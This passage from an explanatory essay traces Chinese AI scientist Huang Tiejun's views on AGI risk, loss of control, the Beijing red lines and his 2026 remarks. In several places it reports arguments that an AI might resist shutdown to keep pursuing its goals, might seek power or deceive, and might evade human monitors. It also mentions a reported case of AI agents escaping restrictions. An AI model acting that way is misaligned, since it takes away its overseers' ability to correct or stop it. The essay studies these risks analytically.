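The argument depends mainly on speed. If a machine thinks a thousand times faster than its supervisor, the ten minutes the supervisor spends reading a log are like a week for the machine, and no human could step in at the right moment. But engineers already control processes that are too fast for them to follow. A nuclear reactor has an automatic system that drops the control rods when a reading goes out of range, and the paper Huang co-wrote in 2021 proposed an automatic monitor for AGI. Such devices work when their designers know in advance what to forbid, but the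 machine's broad knowledge might let it find a harmful course of action that none of them had thought of.

The comparison with "any individual" is less persuasive, because companies and governments would be controlling the machine, with thousands of staff and other machines to help them. Better sensors add little to the argument, because the people monitoring the machine can buy them too.

A machine that could get around every control would not necessarily do so. Chess programs, for example, can beat every human player but do not resist being closed. Huang's conclusion also requires the premise that the machine will pursue goals of its own accord and that human control will get in the way.

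Others have explained why an AI might try to preserve itself. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements by experts and officials in both countries. Fang Binxing of Guangzhou University wrote in 2020 that AI systems might evolve to the point of defending a "right to survive", and harm people to do so. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the US Senate in 2023 that an AI's goal can imply a need to survive, even if nobody intended it to. Suppose a company tells a capable system to keep a factory running. If the factory stops when the system is switched off, the system has to stay on to do its job. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, both cited in the pause letter, make this argument at length. The 2021 paper had left out Bostrom's version.

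Huang does not state such a premise in the remarks preserved in the Logogram essay. The 2021 paper contains part of one, since it attributes loss of control to a machine's consciousness. On that basis, the argument would apply to the neurocomputer he hoped to build, but not obviously to a language model. Yet in 2023 language models were his example of a machine that already knew more than anyone.

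A more modest reading of Huang's observations, which needs no premise about goals, is that people could not be sure such a machine was under control. This matches the weaker conclusion that the 2021 paper supports. Synced (2023) reported that one speaker at the 2023 conference defined an explainable system as one whose behaviour fits a mathematical model or another model that people can comprehend. Many AI systems fail that test. On this reading, Huang's observations support the claim that superhuman AI *may* be uncontrollable, but they do not show that it would be or provide a way to estimate the odds.

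### The atomic bomb and fertiliser

Huang also sorted AI's risks by how people notice them. Some are sudden and large, and alert everyone at once. His example was the detonation of the first atomic bomb. Others build up slowly and are hard to measure, like pollution from chemical fertiliser. He put the low-quality text that language models produce in this second group.

The fertiliser comparison is a good one. No single farm does visible damage, but nitrogen from thousands of farms washes into rivers and feeds algae, which use up the oxygen when they rot. By the time the fish die, the farms depend on the fertiliser. Similarly, one careless machine-written article does little harm, but a great many make it harder for readers to find anything reliable, and later models may train on them. Since no single event will alert people to the harm, somebody has to decide what to measure before it becomes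 obvious.

The atomic bomb is a less reassuring example. People became alarmed when it exploded, and most of the world survived to learn from it. If the first clear demonstration of an uncontrollable AI is the loss of control itself, the alarm may come too late to help. Some scientists also saw the bomb's danger before it exploded. A few days after the pause letter appeared, Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, discussed the Franck Report and the Szilárd petition, two 1945 documents in which scientists from the American bomb project urged restraint before the attack on Hiroshima. Those scientists could reason from physics they understood, but nobody has an equally good theory of what a superhuman machine would do.

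Under Huang's distinction, loss of control could be sudden or gradual. The intelligence explosion described in the 2021 paper would be sudden, while people who handed over one decision after another because the machine was quicker would lose control gradually. The 2015 essay and the 2021 paper had focused on sudden loss of control. Huang was now including slow damage from ordinary products in the same discussion, and by 2023 there were products he could cite as examples.

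### Beijing, March 2024

Huang signed a more specific statement from the second International Dialogues on AI Safety, held in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. At these meetings, Chinese and Western scientists try to agree on how to handle extreme risks from AI. The series' website lists Huang among the statement's 25 signatories, with Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell. Zhang Hongjiang, BAAI's founding chairman, and Wang Zhongyuan, its director, also signed. Huang did not sign the statements from Oxford in October 2023 or Venice in September 2024, though Zhang signed both. Tang Jie, who had once said that governments need not act on pre-trained models, signed the Venice statement.

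The Beijing signatories wrote that unsafe AI "may pose catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes", and that the risks from misuse and loss of control could increase greatly as machines approach or pass human intelligence. They proposed prohibiting the development of systems that can cross any of five red lines, which Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) lists as autonomous replication or improvement, power seeking, assisting weapon development, cyberattacks, and deception. On the second day they presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials and chief executives.

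The red line on autonomous improvement was a departure from Huang's earlier views. In his 2015 essay he had welcomed a machine that could redesign itself, and even the 2021 paper had called for a controlled intelligence explosion. The word "autonomous" leaves some room for a controlled explosion, since a machine that improved itself only with human approval at each step might not cross the line, though the self-directed super brain of the 2015 essay would. The ban on power seeking is also relevant to the step missing from his own argument, because a system that seeks power has a motive to escape control.

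A joint statement is imperfect evidence of what any one signatory thinks. Huang may have cared about some of the red lines more than others, and nothing shows which sentences, if any, he wrote. But he did sign a prohibition, and he did so in China in front of officials.

### An equal investment

Huang also called for "investing as much in responding to risks" as people invest in their passion for development, though he doubted that this was realistic. Applied to budgets, this would mean spending half of all AI research and development funds on responding to risks. His colleagues proposed lower minimums. According to *The State of AI Safety in China*, Kai-Fu Lee, Ya-Qin Zhang and Zhang Hongjiang each backed devoting a minimum share of company staff or funds to safety, between 10% and 20%. The signatories of the international dialogues wanted at least a third.

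The smaller numbers are more useful as policy because an auditor could check them. Huang did not specify a budget, a date or anyone to enforce the commitment, and companies do not report "passion". His remark is more useful as a judgement that handling the risks of AGI takes about as much work as building it. Chinese research on the safety of the most capable models was growing quickly by then, from about six papers a month in the middle of 2023 to nearly 15 by the spring of 2024, but it was still clearly less than half the field.

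He was probably right to doubt it. A company that spends half its budget on safety can expect to fall behind a rival that spends a tenth, unless some rule binds both. The pause letter called for every key actor to take part, and for governments to step in if they would not. Huang's call for equal investment, as quoted, has no such mechanism.

### Twenty years

In 2024 Huang forecast that within 20 years AI would perceive the world as people do and be able to do anything they can, orders of magnitude faster. That date, about 2044, is almost the same as the one his 2015 essay gave for AGI, but the forecast, as the Logogram essay quotes it, no longer mentions brain-like hardware.

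Huang does not explain why he began to sign appeals, but a belief that AGI was closer is unlikely to be the reason, because his forecast date had hardly changed in nine years that included GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4. Many people who grew alarmed after ChatGPT did so because AGI suddenly looked close, and Altman had told Huang's own conference that AI would pass human experts within a decade. Huang's forecast sets a higher bar than Altman's, since it covers perception and every human function as well as expertise. The new evidence Huang cited was what existing systems could already do, above all the general knowledge of language models. He may also have had more occasions to speak, now that journalists and officials were asking about a subject he had been writing on since 2015.

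After making the forecast, he asked, "what will be left for us to do?" This worry about human usefulness would arise even if the machines kept following human instructions.

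## Since 2025: stronger defences, a declared route to AGI, and how commentators judge him

### Spears and shields

In mid-2025, an interviewer asked Huang whether it was contradictory to push for AI that is both more capable and safer. His answer played on the Chinese word for contradiction, 矛盾, which literally means "spear-shield". He said that nobody should blunt a spear for fear that it is too sharp, and that the right response is to build stronger shields. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, which reports the interview, likens his position to "def/acc" (defensive accelerationism), the view that people should speed up defensive technology instead of slowing AI down.

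The word comes from an ancient fable about a merchant who boasts that his spear can pierce anything and that nothing can pierce his shield. A bystander asks what would happen if he used one against the other. Huang's answer has a similar difficulty, because how strong the defences must be depends on how capable the AI is. If laboratories keep making AI more capable, the people who build defences have to keep catching up, and somebody must still decide what to do while they are behind.

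Defences also work better against some dangers than others. When criminals use AI to look for holes in software, its owners can use the same AI to find and repair them first. In a loss of control, the machine itself would be working against its makers' defences, and a superhuman machine might be better at defeating them than its makers were at building them. Huang does not distinguish between the two cases in his answer, as the essay reports it.

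In the interview, he gave no sign of having changed his mind about the pause he supported in 2023. His answer is compatible with that pause, which would have interrupted the development of more powerful AI for only six months. It is harder to reconcile with the red lines he signed in Beijing in March 2024, because a ban on AI that improves itself autonomously would permanently limit AI's capabilities.

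### Did the pause letter delay GPT-5?

Huang also said in the interview that the 2023 letter was why OpenAI had still not released GPT-5. The Logogram essay calls this implausible, and the dates support that judgement. A six-month pause that began when the letter appeared would have ended in September 2023. OpenAI released GPT-5 more than 22 months later, on 7 August 2025, according to its *GPT‑5 登場* (2025) ("Introducing GPT-5").

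OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. GPT-4.5 and o3 followed in early 2025. The letter's signatories had asked laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, and o1 and o3 were clearly better than GPT-4 at mathematics and programming.

The best evidence for Huang's claim is Sam Altman's statement in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. But that statement does little to explain why the company still had no GPT-5 two years later. In April 2025 Altman announced a "change of plans" in a message quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, saying that OpenAI would release o3 and o4-mini first and GPT-5 "in a few months". The GPT-5 that OpenAI eventually released combined a fast model, a reasoning model and a router that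 chooses between them, so it depended on work done in the meantime. According to the Logogram essay, OpenAI also seems to have feared that a small improvement under the GPT-5 name would disappoint people.

The mistake matters because it affects what Huang thinks public appeals can achieve. If he believes that an unenforceable letter held back the leading company for two years, he has less reason to ask for binding rules.

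### A route to AGI

In a 2026 interview with the Chinese science outlet The Intellectual, Huang gave his fullest account of how people will reach AGI. Geopolitechs published an English translation, *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*. He said that since 2018, when OpenAI built the first GPT, people had found a path that works. It combines next-token prediction with the transformer, a network design that can relate any two tokens in a sequence. Huang's example is *Dream of the Red Chamber*, a very long novel in which a hint in one chapter may foreshadow something dozens of chapters later. A transformer can connect the two passages directly.

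Huang argued that next-token prediction works because it captures the purpose of intelligence. He thinks every intelligent system uses the past to infer the future. An animal uses past experience to decide whether to flee, and an economist uses old figures to forecast new ones. He compared the transformer to DNA, which gives an organism its structure, and the data to the environment that then shapes it.

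In 2017 Huang wanted to copy the structure from a brain and then train it. In his 2026 account, engineers design the structure and nearly everything else comes from the data, a possibility he had already allowed for in 2017.

Huang oversimplified the history of AI when he described AI before 2018 as mainly the work of designers who controlled every piece of its logic, "almost like gods". That is true of expert systems, but by 2016 AlphaGo had learned much of its play from data and practice, and the word embeddings he mentions in the same interview came from statistics of text. The change around 2018 was that one training method began to work for many tasks.

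He also said that AGI "has already been realized to a certain extent". He was using the term to mean the ability to do a wide variety of tasks as people do, and he cited the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in conversation. He said that if AGI must be self-aware, it does not exist yet, or the question is at least open. He traced this stricter meaning to the 1990s, when the term appeared. But Mark Gubrud, the American researcher who used the phrase in 1997, wrote that such systems need not be conscious.

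Huang himself tied AGI to consciousness in earlier texts, so the gap between "around 2045" and "already" comes partly from a change of definition. His 2024 forecast was also for a machine with more than general ability, so he could believe both that today's models are general and that the machine he forecast is still many years away.

### Emu3

Huang offered Emu3, a model that BAAI finished in 2024, as new evidence. *Nature* published the paper on it, "Multimodal learning with next-token prediction for large multimodal models", in early 2026. The researchers wanted to know whether the method behind language models would also work for pictures, video and a robot's movements. Huang compared the method to a word-chain game in which every kind of data becomes a set of "digital building blocks" and the model guesses the next block (晋, in *以统一架构让AI学会“接龙”*, "One architecture teaches AI to play word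 chains").

Text already comes in tokens, but a separate network called a tokenizer has to convert pictures. It reduces an image of 512 by 512 pixels to a grid of 64 by 64 cells and represents each cell with the closest match from a list of 32,768 learned codes. The image becomes 4,096 tokens, which a decoder can turn back into pixels. In video, the same number of tokens covers four frames. Five seconds at 24 frames a second is 120 frames, or 30 groups of four, which makes 122,880 tokens. The researchers also gave a robot's actions discrete codes.

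After that, the order of the tokens determines the task, and the penalty for a wrong guess is the same for every task. The model learns to draw when image tokens follow a caption, to describe an image when an answer follows the image and a question, and to act when movements follow a camera image and an instruction.

Other developers had mostly used different kinds of model for different tasks. Image generators such as SDXL rely on diffusion, which starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a picture appears. Systems that answer questions about pictures, such as LLaVA-1.6, attach a separately trained image encoder to a language model. The BAAI team compared Emu3 with both kinds of specialised model and found that it performed about as well or better. Huang said that a version adapted for robots also matched purpose-built models on CALVIN, a simulated test in which a robot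 arm must carry out several instructions in a row.

These results show that one method can cover several kinds of data without a large loss of quality, which many researchers had doubted. They do not show that it is the best method for each, because SDXL, from 2023, and LLaVA-1.6, from January 2024, were already old when *Nature* published the paper. They also do not show that learning from pictures improves a model's reasoning, which would matter more for AGI. Huang pointed to Emu3.5, BAAI's 2025 successor, which he said begins to predict physical cause and effect as it grows.

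The results give the least support to his claim that next-token prediction is "the only universal path", which would require evidence that the alternatives fail. He said that diffusion cannot model the logical connections between words, but LLaDA, a diffusion model of text that researchers at Renmin University of China had trained in 2025, performed about as well as a conventional language model of the same size.

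Huang rejects the view that such models will soon stop improving with scale. He said that only language data is running out, and that laboratories could then train on measurements of molecules, materials and everything else, because the world is infinitely complex. That would guarantee a supply of data, but each new batch might not improve a model enough to justify its cost.

### Building before understanding

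The interviewer suggested to Huang that a system nobody can explain may not count as general intelligence. Huang called this a "typical bookish mindset" and brought up the Wright brothers again. He said principles are welcome but should not be a prerequisite, and that if people waited for a complete theory, they might not build AI in 300 years. He said future researchers would work out the science, and the priority now was engineering and scale. Peking University's Brain-inspired Lab reported that he had made a similar distinction in May 2025 between science, which needs flashes of genius, and technology, which needs resources and trial and error.

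He added that he "used to think that way" before freeing himself from that view. He was most likely referring to an earlier period, perhaps before he settled on copying the brain in 2014, because his 2017 paper had already rejected understanding as a condition for building AGI. Since 2017 he has dropped a different requirement, a detailed map of the brain.

Huang's 2026 position is harder to reconcile with the 2021 paper. Its first source of danger was models that nobody can explain, and its first remedy was research into why deep learning works. The two positions are consistent if engineers can build a system without a theory but need one to trust it. But Liu and colleagues wanted this research to be part of developing AGI, while in 2026 Huang left it to people who come later and said that AGI of a kind is already here. If unexplained models are dangerous, his timetable lengthens the period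 of danger, which he does not mention in the translated interview.

### Parents, children and a black box

Huang spoke about the danger again at BAAI's annual conference in Beijing on 12 and 13 June 2026, where a display read "100 relationships between humans and AI". He suggested that people are the parents and AI is the child, and that the two will come into conflict but nobody can separate them. He also said that AI is something of a black box, that humans cannot possibly control it or ensure that it only benefits them, and that it should be possible to find a way for both to coexist rationally. 任 (2026) reported these remarks in *智源黄铁军：人类与AI就是父母与孩子的关系* ("Humans and AI are parents and children"), in the *Economic Observer*.

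This is a stronger claim than those in the joint statements he signed in 2023 and 2024, which described loss of control as a risk that people could reduce. Here he treats it as a fact about AI, though his tone is calmer. The comparison with a family helps explain the calm, since parents normally lose control of their children and usually come to no harm. But children inherit their parents' biology, depend on them for years, and grow up slowly enough for everyone to adjust. A machine that runs thousands of times faster than people would have none of these safeguards unless its makers found a substitute.

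Wang Jian (王坚), the founder of Alibaba Cloud, who was on stage with Huang, partly disagreed. He said that people should not be too arrogant, that every new technology frightens them at first, and that the first use of fire was at least as significant and frightening as AI. Wang is right that early fear is a poor guide to danger, but his comparison does not rebut Huang's argument, because fire does not plan and people learned to put it out.

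On 13 June Huang answered 24 questions from journalists. 智东西's *70分钟深度对话黄铁军* (2026) ("A 70-minute conversation with Huang Tiejun") summarises his view of self-improving AI as "feasible but not controllable" (可行但不可控), and adds that he opposed exaggerating the danger. In his 2015 essay he had looked forward to such a machine. He also told the journalists that human consciousness in the narrow sense had not appeared in AI, but that AI already behaved in ways that resemble conscious responses. As a reason for hope, he said that AI needs electricity while people need food. But people need electricity too, and farms and power stations both need land, so his remark does not answer Bostrom's point about resources.

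His answer about robots was much more confident. He said that engineers will never let a machine act as it likes, that they can monitor everything it perceives and does and step in at each stage, and that its intentions are completely transparent. The last claim is hard to reconcile with the robot's network being a black box. Perhaps he meant that engineers can record every number in the network, which is true. But recording the numbers is not enough to know what the robot will do or why, a point made about the neurocomputer in the 2021 paper. His answer may hold for a warehouse robot with a narrow job, but he expects robots to match people at everyday physical work within two or three years, so it would soon have to hold for far more capable machines.

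At the conference's opening, Whitfield Diffie, a pioneer of modern cryptography, proposed an alternative to both control by monitoring and coexistence. Engineers should first write an exact specification, then the program, and then a mathematical proof that the program meets the specification, with AI doing much of the proving. According to 智东西's report on the opening day, *智源大会连甩1个大脑3个大模型4个智能体* (2026), he also predicted that machines will run the world by 2050. Proof would give engineers more assurance than watching a robot does, but nobody yet knows how to write "does no harm to people" as a specification.

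### How commentators judge him

The Logogram essay contains the longest English discussion of Huang as a voice on risk. It treats his concern as real but his proposals as underdeveloped, and suggests that hard debate with critics would have improved them. It concedes that some Chinese experts talk about safety mainly to look like farsighted members of a global elite, and considers this motive more likely the more recent and less substantial their engagement is. Judged by recency, the motive is less likely in Huang's case, because he was writing about the subject in 2015.

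His institute's record is the main evidence on the other side. According to the essay, BAAI has not been a major producer of research on AI safety and security. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, under Zhou Bowen, has done much of the best Chinese work on testing AI for dangerous capabilities. But *Turing Award winners speak at Beijing AI conference* (2026) reports that one of the four AI agents BAAI released at the conference identifies harmful proteins, and that BAAI employs at least one AI security researcher, Li Chaozhuo, who interviewed Diffie there. The protein agent is a defence of the kind Huang recommends, but it guards against misuse of biology and would not help anyone control a superhuman machine. Huang has led BAAI for most of its existence and has called for as much investment in handling risks as in development, so BAAI's limited safety research counts against him as well as the institute.

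He also has high hopes for AGI, which may partly explain why he would keep building it even if he takes the danger seriously. The essay quotes him, without a date, calling AGI the "guardian" and "expander" of human civilisation. In his view, it would help with climate change, take people beyond the limits of their bodies, and spread into space while people watch over the Earth.

Political limits make it harder to know what any Chinese public figure believes. The Logogram essay says that prominent people generally avoid contradicting Communist Party guidelines and sometimes repeat a message they have received, but have considerable freedom where the leadership has not settled on a view. On that basis, Huang's earliest statements are the most informative, because he had little to gain from raising the danger in 2015. His advice in 2026 not to exaggerate the danger is harder to interpret. He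 may believe it, or he may be speaking cautiously as chairman of a state-backed institute. The essay also argues that prominent Chinese people's warnings about AI are not propaganda for foreigners, since most are speeches and articles in Chinese for Chinese audiences. That argument applies better to Huang's essays and interviews than to the two international statements he signed.

Some Americans doubt that there is any such debate in China. Thomas Mahnken, of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, told a House hearing on 25 June 2025 that he suspected there was "no parallel conversation going on in the PRC" about the risks. He worried more that the United States would move too slowly. The Logogram essay quotes him and disagrees, and the statements Huang had made over the previous decade are enough to refute the literal claim.

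Others in China have also taken up the risks of AI. Xue Lan, a counsellor to China's State Council, attended the March 2024 meeting in Beijing where Huang signed the red lines, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk. Zeng Yi argued for putting safety first in an interview with a *People's Daily* commentator, published in English as China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026). In July 2026 he told the World Peace Forum in Beijing that the risk of AI causing human extinction had always existed (观察者网's *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026)). On 1 October 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped restrictions, a state newspaper asked in a headline whether AI development needed to slow down (科技日报's *失控事件频发，AI发展需要减速吗* (2026)).

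A narrower version of Mahnken's doubt remains, about whether the conversation changes what Chinese laboratories do. BAAI has produced a modest amount of work on safety, even though its chairman has talked about the danger for longer than almost anyone in China, which suggests that the conversation has had little effect on the laboratories.
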